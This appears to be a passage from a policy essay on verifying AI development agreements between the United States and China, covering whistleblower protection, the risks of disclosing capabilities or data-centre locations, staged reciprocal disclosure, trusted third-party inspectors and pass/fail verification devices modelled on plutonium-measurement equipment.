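Whistleblower protection may be the most useful provision for reassurance, because a foreign government would only have to believe that some employees would talk, even if it trusted neither the company nor the auditor. A large secret programme needs hundreds of staff, and it is less likely to stay hidden if more of them can safely speak. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a forbidden project in a given year, the project would have a 13 per cent chance of remaining secret that year. The real chance would be higher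 because colleagues influence one another, and classified military work falls under different rules.

None of these measures requires a developer that operates only in China to disclose anything. They may reduce Beijing's doubts a little, while American officials remain as unsure about Chinese companies as before.

### The costs of disclosure

One objection to openness is that the truth may frighten rivals. A leader that reveals a large advantage can provoke an attack, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public knowledge makes a highly decisive race less safe. If a weak state is open, its rivals may exploit what they learn, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a country that cannot hide its weakness has more reason to arm.

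Partial disclosure can let each of two rival states rule out the worst case about the other without learning how far ahead or behind it is. The states could agree on a limit, such as the largest permitted training run, and let inspectors confirm only that each is below it. If one is at 90 per cent of the limit and the other at 40, both receive the same certificate. The arrangement has to start before either state passes the limit, because a state that had already passed it would have to refuse, and its refusal would reveal that it had. This favours agreeing early, while the limit is still far above what either side can do.

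A second objection is that disclosure helps competitors catch up. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's assessment. Shoker and colleagues point out that safety research and performance research are largely separate, so developers can share tests and safety methods while protecting what makes their models better. The separation isn't complete, because a competitor can learn from a test result that something is possible and worth copying, even if the result doesn't show how. But governments trying to reassure each other mostly need to know about limits, which give competitors less to copy than record results do.

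Disclosure can also expose targets. A list of data centres would be valuable to a government considering sabotage, especially under a regime such as MAIM. Satellite images already show the largest sites, so confirming their locations reveals little. Details of their power supplies, cooling and network security are more dangerous to disclose, but inspectors could count chips without most of that information.

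Reciprocal disclosure in stages limits the damage if one side acts in bad faith. Suppose each country has 20 sensitive sites. Each could reveal two sites per round over ten rounds instead of handing over a full list at once. A country that stopped after receiving its rival's information would then be ahead by only two sites. But a country with a few huge data centres reveals more of its weakness with each site than a country whose chips are spread among hundreds of small ones. Negotiators would therefore have to match the computing power revealed in each round rather than the number of sites.

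A third party could keep the sensitive details confidential and report only the conclusion. It would be hard to find one that both sides trust. Beijing could not be expected to rely on the evaluator METR alone, for example, because METR is American. A joint team of American and Chinese experts might be easier to trust, because each side would have members on the team who wanted to expose cheating by the other.

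Arms-control experts have tried to replace the third party with a machine. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to measure plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met an agreed standard. An equivalent for AI might run a test on a secret model and display only "pass" or "fail". The host would have to be sure that the device could not leak the model, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the host had not rigged it to display "pass". After six years of work, no treaty had used the plutonium equipment. Plutonium hardly changes, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months, so a device would have to work on models that did not exist when the two sides approved it.
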